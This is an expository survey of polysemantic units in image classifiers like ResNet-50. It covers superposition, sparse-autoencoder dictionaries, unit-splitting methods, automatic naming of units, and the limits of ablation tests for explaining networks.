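ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a direction at right angles to all the others. The classes alone therefore don't force units to respond to unrelated things. But parts, textures and scenes could outnumber the dimensions. If each class had ten distinctive properties, there would be up to 10,000 features. If the average property belonged to four classes, there would be 2,500, which is still more than 2,048.

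The last hidden layer may not need to represent all of these separately. The output layer computes only 1,000 scores, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the softmax output, so the last hidden layer can affect the prediction only through 999 independent numbers. As long as a fox's muzzle raises the score for "red fox", the training loss doesn't directly depend on whether the muzzle can be read separately from that layer. Earlier layers have more need to represent many features, because later layers still have to combine them.

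The number of units also doesn't fully explain why units respond to unrelated classes. ResNet-50 seems to have far more class detectors with its V2 weights than with its V1 weights, even though the number of units is the same. Either the V2 network represents fewer features in that layer, or something other than a shortage of units makes the V1 units respond to so many classes.

When a network's last hidden layer has fewer units than there are classes, the class directions must overlap. ResNet18 has 512 units in that layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so at least one pair of directions must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.03 or more. Classes are well suited to superposition because each is rare and a photograph usually has only one label.

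Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues that test the effect of such overlaps. In small artificial classifiers with as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were at right angles and all 1,000 adversarial attacks failed. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with a narrow bottleneck, successful attacks followed the overlaps between class directions more closely as the bottleneck tightened. This is some of the best evidence that sharing dimensions affects image classifiers, but it concerns overlap between classes, not between the parts and textures that people see in polysemantic units.

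The same survey reports that Kong and colleagues split units into several smaller ones while keeping the total number of connections the same. On logical tasks, this made the units less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, especially where many features had shared each unit. Convolutional networks also became more accurate. This fits the idea that features compete for units, although better accuracy alone doesn't show that the image classifiers' units became less polysemantic.

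### Telling the explanations apart

A unit that is active for many classes may represent one concept that those classes share, several features in superposition, or a rotated mixture of features. Counting the classes doesn't distinguish between these cases.

| What the unit carries | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| One shared concept, such as fur | Hiding the property lowers the unit's activation in every class, and adding it to pictures of other classes raises it |
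| Several features in superposition | The layer has more readable features than dimensions, their directions overlap, and some readings get worse when several features are present |
| A rotated mixture | The layer has no more features than dimensions, their directions are at right angles, and a linear readout recovers each feature whatever else is present |
| A chance collision | Other units have little to do, and the combination changes when training starts from new random weights |

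If a unit responds to both frogs and trucks, a researcher could test whether the two features interfere by finding a direction for each, measuring the angle between them, and taking readings along both directions for pictures of a frog next to a truck. The features interfere if the directions overlap and both readings fall, but not if the directions are at right angles and both readings stay at full strength. The test needs control pictures, such as a frog next to a plain box the same size as the truck, because any added object covers part of the scene and leaves less room for the frog.

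Even a clear result would apply only to this pair of features. The frog and truck directions could be at right angles while each overlaps with hundreds of other features. To show that the layer as a whole uses superposition, someone would have to read out more than 2,048 features from it.

A linear readout can also understate how well a hidden activation encodes a feature, so a failed linear test is weak evidence that the feature is missing. When two independent on/off features point in opposite directions along one dimension, the hidden activation is $f_1 - f_2$. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU readout, the explained share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

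Retraining is easier because it doesn't require a list of features, but it can't identify superposition by itself. If a network retrained from new random weights also has a unit that responds to both frogs and trucks, chance is an unlikely explanation. The unit could still result from superposition, since features that rarely occur together are good candidates for sharing a unit in every network trained on the same photographs. It could also respond to a property that frogs and trucks have in common.

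The other tests are difficult mainly because nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained classifier. Researchers have to estimate the features from the activations, most often with sparse autoencoders.

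## Separating mixed units into single-concept features

Researchers have two main ways to find the separate features behind a mixed unit. They can train a sparse autoencoder, which describes a whole layer with a new, larger set of features, or they can split one unit according to which units in the previous layer activate it. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that involves many units, but it loses some of the information in the layer. Splitting can leave the network's output unchanged, but it handles only one unit at a time.

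### Learning a dictionary for a layer

A sparse autoencoder learns from a layer's activations on many images. In a convolutional network, each position of the map gives its own list of activations, with one number per channel. The autoencoder converts this list $x$ into a longer list $u$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = uV$$

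Each row of $V$ is the direction of one feature, and the rows together form the dictionary. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active, either by penalizing the activations or by keeping only the $k$ largest (TopK). It uses no concept or class labels. Researchers then decide what each feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most.

The two-unit layer from the previous section, with fur, wheels and windows along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), shows why it helps to keep few features active. A dictionary with these three directions can rebuild the activations for a picture with only a wheel using one active feature, while a dictionary with directions along the two units would need two. If most pictures contain only one of the three properties, training favours the dictionary with one direction per property. The directions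 don't have to line up with the units, so the same method can also undo a rotation.

The autoencoder works less well for features that occur together. Its encoder is a simple readout much like the one in the toy network, which recovered fur and wheels at half strength when both were present. If a combination is common, the autoencoder may also learn a separate feature for "fur and a wheel", because it can then represent both with one active feature instead of two.

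### A classifier that runs on its dictionary

Most sparse autoencoders only help to analyse a network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead build one into their classifier, FaCT, so that the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstructed activations.

They start from a B-cos network, a type of image classifier whose layers have no constant terms and in which a unit responds less if its input points in a different direction from its weights. For any one image, such a network amounts to a single set of multiplications, so one can calculate how much each part of the input adds to each output. They keep the trained network fixed and insert a TopK autoencoder, also without constant terms. The score of class $c$ is then

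$$L_c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \tilde{w}^{\,c}_{ijk}(U)\, U_{ijk}$$

where $U_{ijk}$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\tilde{w}$ is its weight for this particular image. The contributions of the features add up exactly to the score. For example, a feature for the colour yellow in an early layer supplies 4.3% of a score for "school bus". The contributions of the pixels add up to a feature's activation in the same way, and so do those of earlier features. An early "curve" feature supplies 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" feature.

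Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built versions from a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. In the last block of the ResNet-50, 16,384 features replace 2,048 channels, and at most 16 are active at each position. ImageNet accuracy dropped by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same B-cos networks. The extra computation is small; for example, the DenseNet took 108 to 112 seconds to process 50,000 images, up from 104.

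A version trained on the 200 bird species lost less than one point of accuracy. Without any attribute labels, it learned features for heads, beaks and legs that several species share. It also learned features for branches and water, which a list of bird attributes would leave out even if the classifier relied on them.

### How many classes share a dictionary feature

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured how class-specific the features are by calculating each feature's concept-label entropy, following PatchSAE, a 2025 sparse autoencoder for vision models. The values varied widely in both the DenseNet and the vision transformer, even close to the output. A "fox head" feature was active for only two classes, so its entropy can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. "Animal eyes" had a higher entropy, and "fur" and "white shirt" were spread over many classes. The transformer had features for a junco's beak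 and a Saint Bernard's fur, as well as for branches and human hands.

In the DenseNet, an earlier block had a larger share of high-entropy features than the last block, as expected if early layers detect colours and textures that many classes share. But the last block also had many shared features, so depth alone doesn't turn features into class detectors.

The entropies of dictionary features and ordinary units aren't directly comparable. TopK sets all but a few features to zero at each position, which removes many of the weak activations that can make an ordinary unit's entropy misleadingly high. A feature could therefore have a much lower entropy than a unit that responds strongly to the same classes.

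A method can find both class-specific and shared features only if it analyses all classes together. CRAFT (2023) analyses one class at a time. It collects the activations for images of that class and factorises them into a few directions that combine with non-negative weights. Every concept it finds belongs to one class by construction, so a list of CRAFT concepts isn't evidence that a network's features are class-specific.

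Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball picture that the network labels "volleyball". CRAFT's lists for the two classes contained similar concepts, including one for the floor in each, with nothing to link them. FaCT has single features for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs, and all four contribute to both class scores. Two other features each contribute to only one score. FaCT's explanation therefore separates what the two sports have in common from what distinguishes them.

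Dictionary features can also serve as the concept layer of a bottleneck model. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes one such model, DN-CBM, which takes its concept directions from a sparse autoencoder and trains a linear classifier on them. The number of classes that share each unit then depends on the network and the autoencoder rather than on concept labels, and the units get their names afterwards.

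The names given to features can be imprecise. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to label the features in the basketball example, choosing the best of three suggestions for each. "Balls" and "jerseys" fit well, but they labeled the sports-shirt feature "rugby" and the limbs feature "flexible".

### Scoring whether a feature has one meaning

To test whether a feature represents one concept, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use another vision model, DINOv2, to compare what activates the feature in different images. For each image $I$, they average DINOv2's description of the picture over the pixels that activate feature $k$, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more. If $E^k(I)$ is this average and $S^{k,I}$ is the image's share of the feature's total activation, then

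$$\text{consistency}_k = \sum_{I \ne J} S^{k,I} S^{k,J} \cos\big(E^k(I), E^k(J)\big)$$

The final score is the average over all features minus the value for a made-up feature that highlights random parts of each image. This baseline is close to zero for images drawn from all classes but 0.40 for images from a single class, because photographs of the same class look alike. Without the subtraction, a method like CRAFT would have an unfair advantage.

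In the last block of the ResNet-50, the channels of the B-cos network scored 0.09 for consistency and FaCT's features scored 0.37. The gap was similar in an earlier block of the DenseNet, with scores of 0.11 and 0.39. But a feature that was active for only one class and highlighted random parts of that class's pictures would score about 0.40, slightly above FaCT's average. Part of FaCT's advantage could therefore come from its features being more class-specific than channels, rather than from each feature detecting one part or texture. Comparing features and channels with the same entropy would help test this.

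The score also agrees with human judgement to some extent. Thirty-eight volunteers rated the interpretability of features and channels from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that activated each most. The 200 randomly chosen features and 60 channels came from early and late layers of the DenseNet and were divided among ten groups of volunteers. Volunteers rated features far higher than channels in both early and late layers. Every volunteer's ranking of the late-layer items correlated positively with the consistency score, and for 20 of the 38 the correlation was above 0.7.

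Highlighting the relevant pixels also raised the ratings, by about half a point for early features. But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show this comparison for features that had averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. Some of these probably had low ratings by chance and would have scored higher with new raters even without highlighting. A weaker second meaning also may not appear in ten images per feature.

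### Splitting a unit by what activates it

The other approach is based on the idea that if a unit responds to two unrelated things, different units in the previous layer probably activate it in each case.

Suppose a frog-or-truck unit receives input from three units that detect wet skin, wheels and edges, with weights of 2, 2 and 1. A picture of a frog activates the wet skin and edge units at 1, so the three contributions are 2, 0 and 1. A picture of a truck activates the wheel and edge units at 1, so the contributions are 0, 2 and 1. The total is 3 for both pictures, but the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. For a fur unit, pictures of dogs and cats would give similar lists, even though dogs and cats are different classes.

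Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this idea to sort a unit's images:

1. They take the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, they estimate how much every unit in the previous layer contributes, by multiplying its activation by the effect that a small change in it would have.
3. They group these lists of contributions into clusters, usually two, and treat each cluster as a "virtual" unit.

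PURE split one ResNet unit into "hairy dog" and "maze", and another into "printed letters" and "orca". Its evaluation crops each image to the part that activates the unit and uses CLIP to measure the distances between crops, which should be small within a cluster and large between clusters. PURE did better on this test than an older method that clusters images by the activations of the whole layer. Other objects in the picture can distort the older method's clusters. For example, a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon does so whether the picture also contains an airplane or a boat, but the layer's activations differ between the two pictures.

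According to Dreyer and colleagues, a few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer look noticeably polysemantic, and most look rather monosemantic. This is compatible with the finding that ordinary units respond to many classes. But 100 images are only 0.2% of the 50,000 they searched, so the count could miss units with a weaker second meaning. The network's weights also came from an improved training recipe, and the count could differ for other weights.

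CLIP is also a biased measure of whether images share a concept. One unit seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters. When the number of clusters is fixed at two, PURE also splits units that have only one meaning. For example, it might split a fur unit into one virtual unit for dogs and another for bears, which would look more class-specific but be no more monosemantic than the original.

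Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, check whether a channel detects the same concept in different classes before splitting it. They first select channels that supply more than 3% of the evidence for each of at least two classes, in at least three quarters of each class's training images. They then average the contributions from the previous layer for each class. A channel counts as polysemantic only if the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5, so one that detects the same thing in two dog breeds should stay whole.

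One way to split a mixed channel is to copy it and remove some connections from each copy. In the frog-or-truck example, the frog copy keeps the weights 2, 0 and 1, and the truck copy keeps 0, 2 and 1. Adding these copies would count the edges twice, so a third copy with weights 0, 0 and 1 is subtracted. For a frog, the three copies have activations of 3, 1 and 1, and 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, the original activation, so later layers receive the same input as before.

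In an ImageNet ResNet-50, this method split a channel that responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers into one copy for each. Averaged across all the split channels, images of the first class activated the matching copy at 114% of the original level and the other copy at −9%. For the second class, the values were 125% and −21%. These images were not used to make the split, so the copies reliably separate the two classes. Each copy may still have more than one meaning, because the method relies on class labels and can't find a unit that mixes two concepts within one class, such as an animal and the snow behind it.

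### Clean features and exact preservation

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, combine PURE's clustering without labels with an exact split. They collect the positions or image patches that activate a unit most, calculate the contributions from the previous layer, and use a clustering method that chooses the number of groups itself. They then divide the unit's weights among the groups. If a previous unit clearly matters more to one group, that group gets its whole weight. If it matters about equally to all, each gets an equal part:

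$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} w_j^{(c)} = W_j \quad \text{for every previous unit } j$$

In the example, the frog subunit gets weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the truck subunit gets 0, 2 and 0.5. A frog activates the frog subunit at 2.5 and the truck subunit at 0.5, which add up to 3 without a correction. The truck subunit still responds weakly to frogs because both groups use the edges.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several sparse autoencoders on a layer of DINOv2, allowing eight features per original unit. The table gives part of their results. "Coherence" measures how similar a feature's top images are in the model's own representation. "Prediction" measures how well a single concept predicts the feature's activation over the whole image set, so it also reflects weaker activations. The last two columns show how much of the original layer each method preserves.

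| Method | Coherence | Prediction | ImageNet accuracy | Variance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

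Learning a dictionary doesn't guarantee cleaner features. The JumpReLU autoencoder preserved almost everything, but its features were less coherent than the original units. The TopK autoencoder's features were more coherent, but accuracy fell by 2 points. DUNE scored best on both measures of meaning without any loss, but in an evaluation by three vision-language models it came second to a matrix factorisation that preserved only 57% of the variance.

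Any division of the weights that adds up to the original preserves the network, even a random one, so DUNE's 100% isn't evidence that its subunits are meaningful. Only the first two columns measure how good the split is. The autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage, because Bağcı and colleagues trained them on only two patches per image. The coherence score may also favour DUNE somewhat, because DUNE forms its groups from the activations of the same model that is used to measure their similarity.

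A test on a model that writes image captions is less open to this concern. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits most responsible for one object, such as a cake, and checked whether the caption stopped mentioning the cake but kept everything else. Suppressing DUNE's subunits removed the object with less damage to the rest of the caption than suppressing the original units or those of the four autoencoders they tested.

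A more basic limitation of splitting is that it doesn't combine the parts of a feature that involves many units. If "fur" involves 40 units, each may yield its own fur subunit. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this duplication, and that removing it would make the result inexact. DUNE's activations are also dense and sometimes negative, so an explanation can't just list the few features that are on. A sparse autoencoder gives shorter lists, and its features can represent combinations of units.

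### Objections to learned dictionaries

**Different runs give different features.** Rocchi and colleagues point out that many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. A small change in the settings or the random starting weights can therefore lead to quite different features. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite a stability score of 0.5 (1 would mean identical features) from earlier research on TopK autoencoders trained from different starting weights. Their own DenseNet dictionaries scored 0.76 in an early block and 0.70 in the last. But they varied the number of active features, not the starting weights, so these scores don't show that FaCT is more stable.

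One remedy is to restrict the dictionary, as archetypal autoencoders do by allowing only directions that are averages of real activations. In a test by Bağcı and colleagues, features from archetypal autoencoders were 86.9% similar between runs, the highest value for any autoencoder. DUNE's features were 91.7% similar. Features must be stable to describe the network, but a stable method can still find the same wrong features every time.

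Rocchi and colleagues propose checking the content of an autoencoder's features by training a supervised concept bottleneck on the same network and testing how well the features recover its concepts. On ImageNet, the features of an autoencoder trained on a ResNet-50 predicted 71% of the variance in the concept scores, against 32% for an autoencoder with random weights. On the bird images, the figures were 96% and 85%, so a high score there is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned anything.

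Another of their measures is how much of the bottleneck's concept directions one can rebuild by adding dictionary directions together. The random dictionary scored higher on this, 65% against 25% on the birds, perhaps because random directions point everywhere. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures.

**Features split as the dictionary grows.** A small dictionary might have one feature for fur, while a larger one has separate features for ten kinds of fur. If the single feature is equally active for 100 classes, its entropy is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If each of the ten narrower features is equally active for ten of those classes, its entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The larger dictionary's features look much more class-specific, although the network is the same. The entropies that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report therefore depend partly on dictionary size.

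One dictionary size may be reasonable for a given purpose, even if no size is correct. Rocchi and colleagues found the best overall match with supervised concepts when the dictionary had about twice as many features as the layer had units. Larger dictionaries recovered the concepts slightly better as a group, but single features matched single concepts less well. FaCT's dictionary for the last block of the ResNet-50 is eight times the size of the layer. Repeating the entropy measurement with several dictionary sizes would show which features stay shared at every size. Size alone is a weaker explanation for why one dictionary contains both narrow and broad features.

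**Some features are always active.** In some training runs, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found features that were on for more than 60% of the activations, and others that were never on. They saw signs of always-active features in PatchSAE's results too. Such a feature can have an entropy close to the maximum of 6.9 without representing any concept that the classes share, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents something like "fur".

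The FaCT paper suggests that always-active features may store the average activation, since its autoencoder has no constant term that could do so. Among runs with similar accuracy, the paper uses those with fewer always-active and inactive features, but a few remained. Deleting these few in early layers caused a sharp drop in accuracy. The sharp drop disappeared when the test was repeated without deleting them, and FaCT's contributions still identified important features better than older importance measures did.

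**The explanation may not match the network.** In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested whether the concepts and importances shown to a user are enough to reproduce a network's output. For each class, they multiplied the activations of five concepts by their importances, summed the results, and converted the class scores into probabilities. Their error is 0 if these probabilities match the network's and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They checked that the network's own output weights have an error of 0 and that random concepts have a high error.

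For a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of objects, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest error of the seven methods, at 0.195. CRAFT's error was 0.878, even though its highest-scoring class matched the network's in 91% of cases. An explanation can therefore match the network's top class while badly misrepresenting how confident the network is.

Kumar and Ahuja blame this partly on concepts learned from only one class, because such concepts describe pictures of other classes badly. If so, that is another reason to learn concepts from all classes together. But it can't be the whole explanation, since another method with shared concepts did as badly as CRAFT, and two methods with separate concepts for each class had errors of about 0.4. The latter two methods describe each concept with several directions instead of one.

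FaCT doesn't approximate a separate network. It makes its predictions from the features themselves, and their contributions add up exactly. However, these contributions explain only FaCT, which is slightly less accurate than the network it came from and may make different mistakes. The weights in the sum also change from image to image. In a layer far from the output, removing a feature changes the others' weights, so its contribution isn't necessarily how much the score would fall without it.

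Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this by deleting features in order of their contribution, and the class score fell faster than when features were ordered by other measures of importance. Kumar and Ahuja distrust such tests in general because setting a concept to zero can produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network may respond to these erratically. Their objection weakens the deletion results but not the exact sum, which follows from how FaCT calculates its scores. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure applies only to the last layer, so it can't be used to judge how faithful explanations of earlier layers are.

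## What mixed units mean for explaining a network

Sparse autoencoders and splitting methods replace a network's units with cleaner ones, but many explanations still rely on the original units. A researcher looks at the pictures that activate a unit, names the unit, and perhaps switches it off to see what changes. If the unit responds to unrelated things, each of these steps can be misleading.

### Pictures of what activates a unit

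The simplest way to interpret a unit is to look at the photographs that activate it most. This can hide a second meaning if one meaning activates the unit more strongly than the other. Take the ResNet-50 channel that responds to burritos and dog bodies, and suppose burritos always activate it at 10 and dog bodies at 8. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of burritos, so the top 50 images are all burritos. More than 5,000 photographs of dogs come after them, but someone who stops at 50 will think the channel detects only burritos.

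Another method, activation maximisation, starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The result depends on the starting image and on what the method optimises. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, discusses a unit for which three slightly different runs produced pictures that suggest cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. A single run could easily miss some of these.

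It can also blend the meanings into one confusing picture. Görgün and colleagues show this for four ResNet-50 channels, using an existing method called MACO. The four are the burrito channel, the one for abacuses and bell peppers, one for mattresses and race cars, and one for submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a family of songbirds).

VITAL, the paper's own method, generates a picture whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real images that activate the unit. It gives more weight to activations that are relevant to the unit, and it doesn't try to maximise the unit's own activation. For a mixed channel, VITAL sorts 1,000 image patches into clusters and generates a picture for each cluster, so the burrito and the dog appear in separate pictures.

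VITAL can only show meanings that occur among the patches. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs for most classes, so if every burrito ranked above every dog, even the top 1,000 patches would contain no dogs. VITAL would also split a unit that has only one meaning, as PURE does with a fixed number of clusters.

People seem to find VITAL's pictures clearer. In a 2025 study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 participants rated how well generated pictures matched the image patches that most activated ten hidden units. VITAL's pictures got far more high ratings than MACO's. In a second study, 42 participants answered multiple-choice questions about nine randomly chosen hidden units. They were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with an older method.

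Neither study tested whether people notice a unit's second meaning. If all the reference patches show burritos, raters should give a picture of a burrito the top rating even if the unit also responds to dogs. A random sample of nine units also probably contained few mixed ones. If a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 last-layer units are noticeably polysemantic, as Dreyer and colleagues estimated, nine random units from that layer would include about one.

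### Names for the strongest activations

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, gives units names automatically. It uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts and colours. For each unit, it stretches the activation map to the size of the photograph and marks the positions whose activations are in the unit's top 0.5% over the whole dataset. The unit's name is the concept whose outlines overlap most with the marked area:

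$$\mathrm{IoU}(k, C) = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap S_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup S_C(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the area marked for unit $k$ in image $x$, and $S_C(x)$ is the area that people outlined as concept $C$. The score, intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

A mixed unit still gets a single name. Suppose sofas and waterfalls each cover 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, and a unit also marks 0.5%, half on sofas and half on waterfalls. Its score for sofas is the overlap (0.25%) divided by the combined area (0.75%), or 0.33. Its score for waterfalls is the same, so a tiny difference would decide the name. A poor sofa detector that marked the same amount of area, half on sofas and half scattered at random, would also score 0.33 for sofas, so this score can't be used to tell a mixed unit from an imprecise one.

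Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allow names that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The mixed unit scores 0.5 for "sofa or waterfall", so the method chooses this longer name, which shows both meanings. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method keeps the ten best formulas at each step and tries adding one more concept to each.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, with a list of 1,105 concepts. The average score rose from 0.059 with single names to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas don't always reveal a mixture. For example, Network Dissection named one unit "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The first name was too narrow, but the unit has a fairly coherent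 meaning.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random units and judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic. For another 28 units, the words in the formula seemed unrelated but the images had something in common. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Judging by the formulas alone would have counted these 28 units as polysemantic too, raising the share to 53%.

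Some of the 40 units might also respond to a single property that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have done little to identify such concepts, so any count of polysemantic units depends partly on which properties the people judging the units can recognize.

Even the best name often leaves out most of what activates a unit. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured how much of a unit's active area lies inside the named concept. For the last layer of a ResNet-18, the average was 14% with Network Dissection and 15% with formulas that combine three concepts. Some of the active area spills over the edges of objects because the activation maps are coarse, and a rare concept may be too small to fill it. But the figures are low enough that a name alone is a poor guide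 to where a unit responds.

### Names for the whole range of activations

A name based on the top 0.5% of activations ignores all weaker ones. La Rosa and colleagues therefore divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and find a formula of three concepts for each range. One unit responds to streets in all five ranges, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises. For unit 368, the formulas include windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third.

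They also inspected 128 random units, and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the concepts in all of its ranges were related:

| Study | Activations considered | Names per unit | Share judged polysemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Top 0.5% | One formula of up to ten concepts | 31% |
| La Rosa and colleagues | All non-zero activations | Five formulas of three concepts | About 85% |

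La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, uses the 85% figure differently, stating that Mu and Andreas found 85% of units to have a single meaning. Mu and Andreas's paper gives 69%.

The two studies don't necessarily disagree about the strongest activations. A unit with five names has more chances to be counted as mixed than a unit with one. If each name had a 31% chance of being mixed, independently of the others, the share of units with at least one mixed name would be 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%. Real ranges aren't independent, and the stricter count also requires the ranges to be related to one another, so the close match with 85% is partly a coincidence. La Rosa and colleagues call their evaluation subjective and treat the number only as an indication.

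Some of the names for weak activations don't show that a unit has learned anything. When La Rosa and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks, every range got names such as "black or blue or grey". In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the weakest ranges had names of this kind. La Rosa and colleagues exclude these names when judging whether a unit is mixed. Yet the weakest range had the highest average overlap score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest, because common colours cover large areas and so overlap well with any large marked area. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a unit detects something, and comparison with an untrained network is a useful check.

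Weaker activations also affect the network's predictions. La Rosa removed one range of activations at a time from the last layer and counted how many predictions changed. Removing the weakest range changed 9.7% of predictions, removing the strongest changed 13.8%, and removing any of the three in the middle changed between 11.6% and 12.9%. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, about as many as removing a whole range, so a single very strong activation probably matters more than a single weak one. A name based on the top 0.5% describes important activations but leaves out others that together affect many predictions.

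### Switching a mixed unit off or turning it up

Changing a unit in the last hidden layer changes the score of every class to which it has a nonzero weight. Suppose the burrito-and-dog channel has a weight of 1 for "burrito" and for every dog breed, and 0 for "tabby cat". A photograph of a pug activates it at 3, and the scores are 10 for "pug" and 8 for "tabby cat". Someone who believes the channel detects burritos switches it off to make the network ignore them. The score for "pug" falls to 7, and the network labels the pug a tabby cat. Raising the activation by 5 to make "burrito" more likely would also add 5 to the score of every dog breed.

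A fur unit affects many classes too, but anyone who knows its name can predict which ones. A mixed unit's name leaves out its other meaning, so someone who relies on the name can miss some of the classes the unit affects. For someone editing a network, whether a unit is polysemantic therefore matters more than how many classes share it.

Mu and Andreas exploited a mixed unit without changing the network. One of the units that contributed most to the class "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The change was quite reliable unless the igloo was too small. It didn't occur across the other networks they tried, which suggests that the association was specific to this ResNet-18.

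The experiment is good evidence that the unit's name helped to predict the mistake, but it doesn't prove that the unit caused the mistake. An igloo could also activate other units that favour "clean room". A stricter test would paste in the igloo while holding the unit at its previous activation. If the network still answered "corridor", that would show the unit was necessary for the mistake. The caption experiment by Bağcı and colleagues is more direct evidence of side effects, because suppressing whole units did more unintended damage than suppressing subunits.

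Removing a unit may not reveal everything it detects if other units detect the same thing. Suppose a photograph of a burrito also activates the channel at 3, and the scores are 12 for "burrito" and 6 for the runner-up, because several other units detect burritos. Without the channel, "burrito" still wins by 9 to 6. Removing the channel changes the pug prediction but not the burrito prediction, so the channel looks like a dog unit, although it responds equally to both photographs.

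Increasing the unit's activation avoids part of this problem. In the last hidden layer, a given increase changes the scores by the same amount no matter how many other units detect burritos. But a large increase can produce a combination of activations that no photograph would cause. This method also shows only how the unit can affect the scores, not how much it contributes to them for ordinary photographs.

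### Whether a matching unit represents the concept

Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. Top images, synthesised pictures and names test only the first condition. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against treating a unit's name as proof of causation, or the lack of a name as proof that the network doesn't encode a concept.

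They did find that the better a formula fitted a unit, the more accurate the network was on images that activated the unit, with a correlation of 0.31. This fits the idea that units with clear meanings are useful, but it doesn't show that the units caused the correct answers, since scenes full of clearly recognisable objects may be easier to classify.

Freiesleben considers even the evidence for the first condition weak. Network Dissection counts a unit as a match at a score of only 0.04, and the best examples reach only about 0.30. However, low scores partly result from the activation threshold, which limits how much area a unit marks. If a concept covers 5% of all positions and the unit marks only 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.1, even if everything the unit marks lies on the concept. A score of 0.04 could therefore come from a poor detector of a small object or a fairly good detector of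 a large one.

On the second condition, he cites ablation experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which silencing a unit lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average. He also notes that Network Dissection linked up to 37 units of a ResNet to the concept "airplane". He expects that removing all 37 would only slightly reduce the network's ability to recognise airplanes, and takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concept.

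That prediction doesn't follow from the effects of single units, because the 37 airplane units may compensate for one another. Zhou and colleagues saw much larger losses when they silenced five or ten units chosen for their effect on a class. Those weren't the airplane units, so the question remains open for the 37. But the evidence that a concept seldom depends on one unit is stronger than the evidence that the matching units have no role.

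Freiesleben's conditions also don't rule out mixed units. The burrito-and-dog channel could meet both conditions for burritos and again for dogs. A causal test can show that a unit has the role its name suggests, but someone relying on that name also needs to know whether the unit has an unrelated role.

### Directions, groups and causal tests

One response is to stop naming single units. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes research on circuits, which are groups of components that together closely reproduce a network's behaviour on a narrow task. A circuit can include mixed units without confusion if only one of their meanings comes up in that task. In a circuit that distinguishes dogs from cats, the burrito-and-dog channel acts as a dog detector, but this explanation may fail if the picture also contains a burrito.

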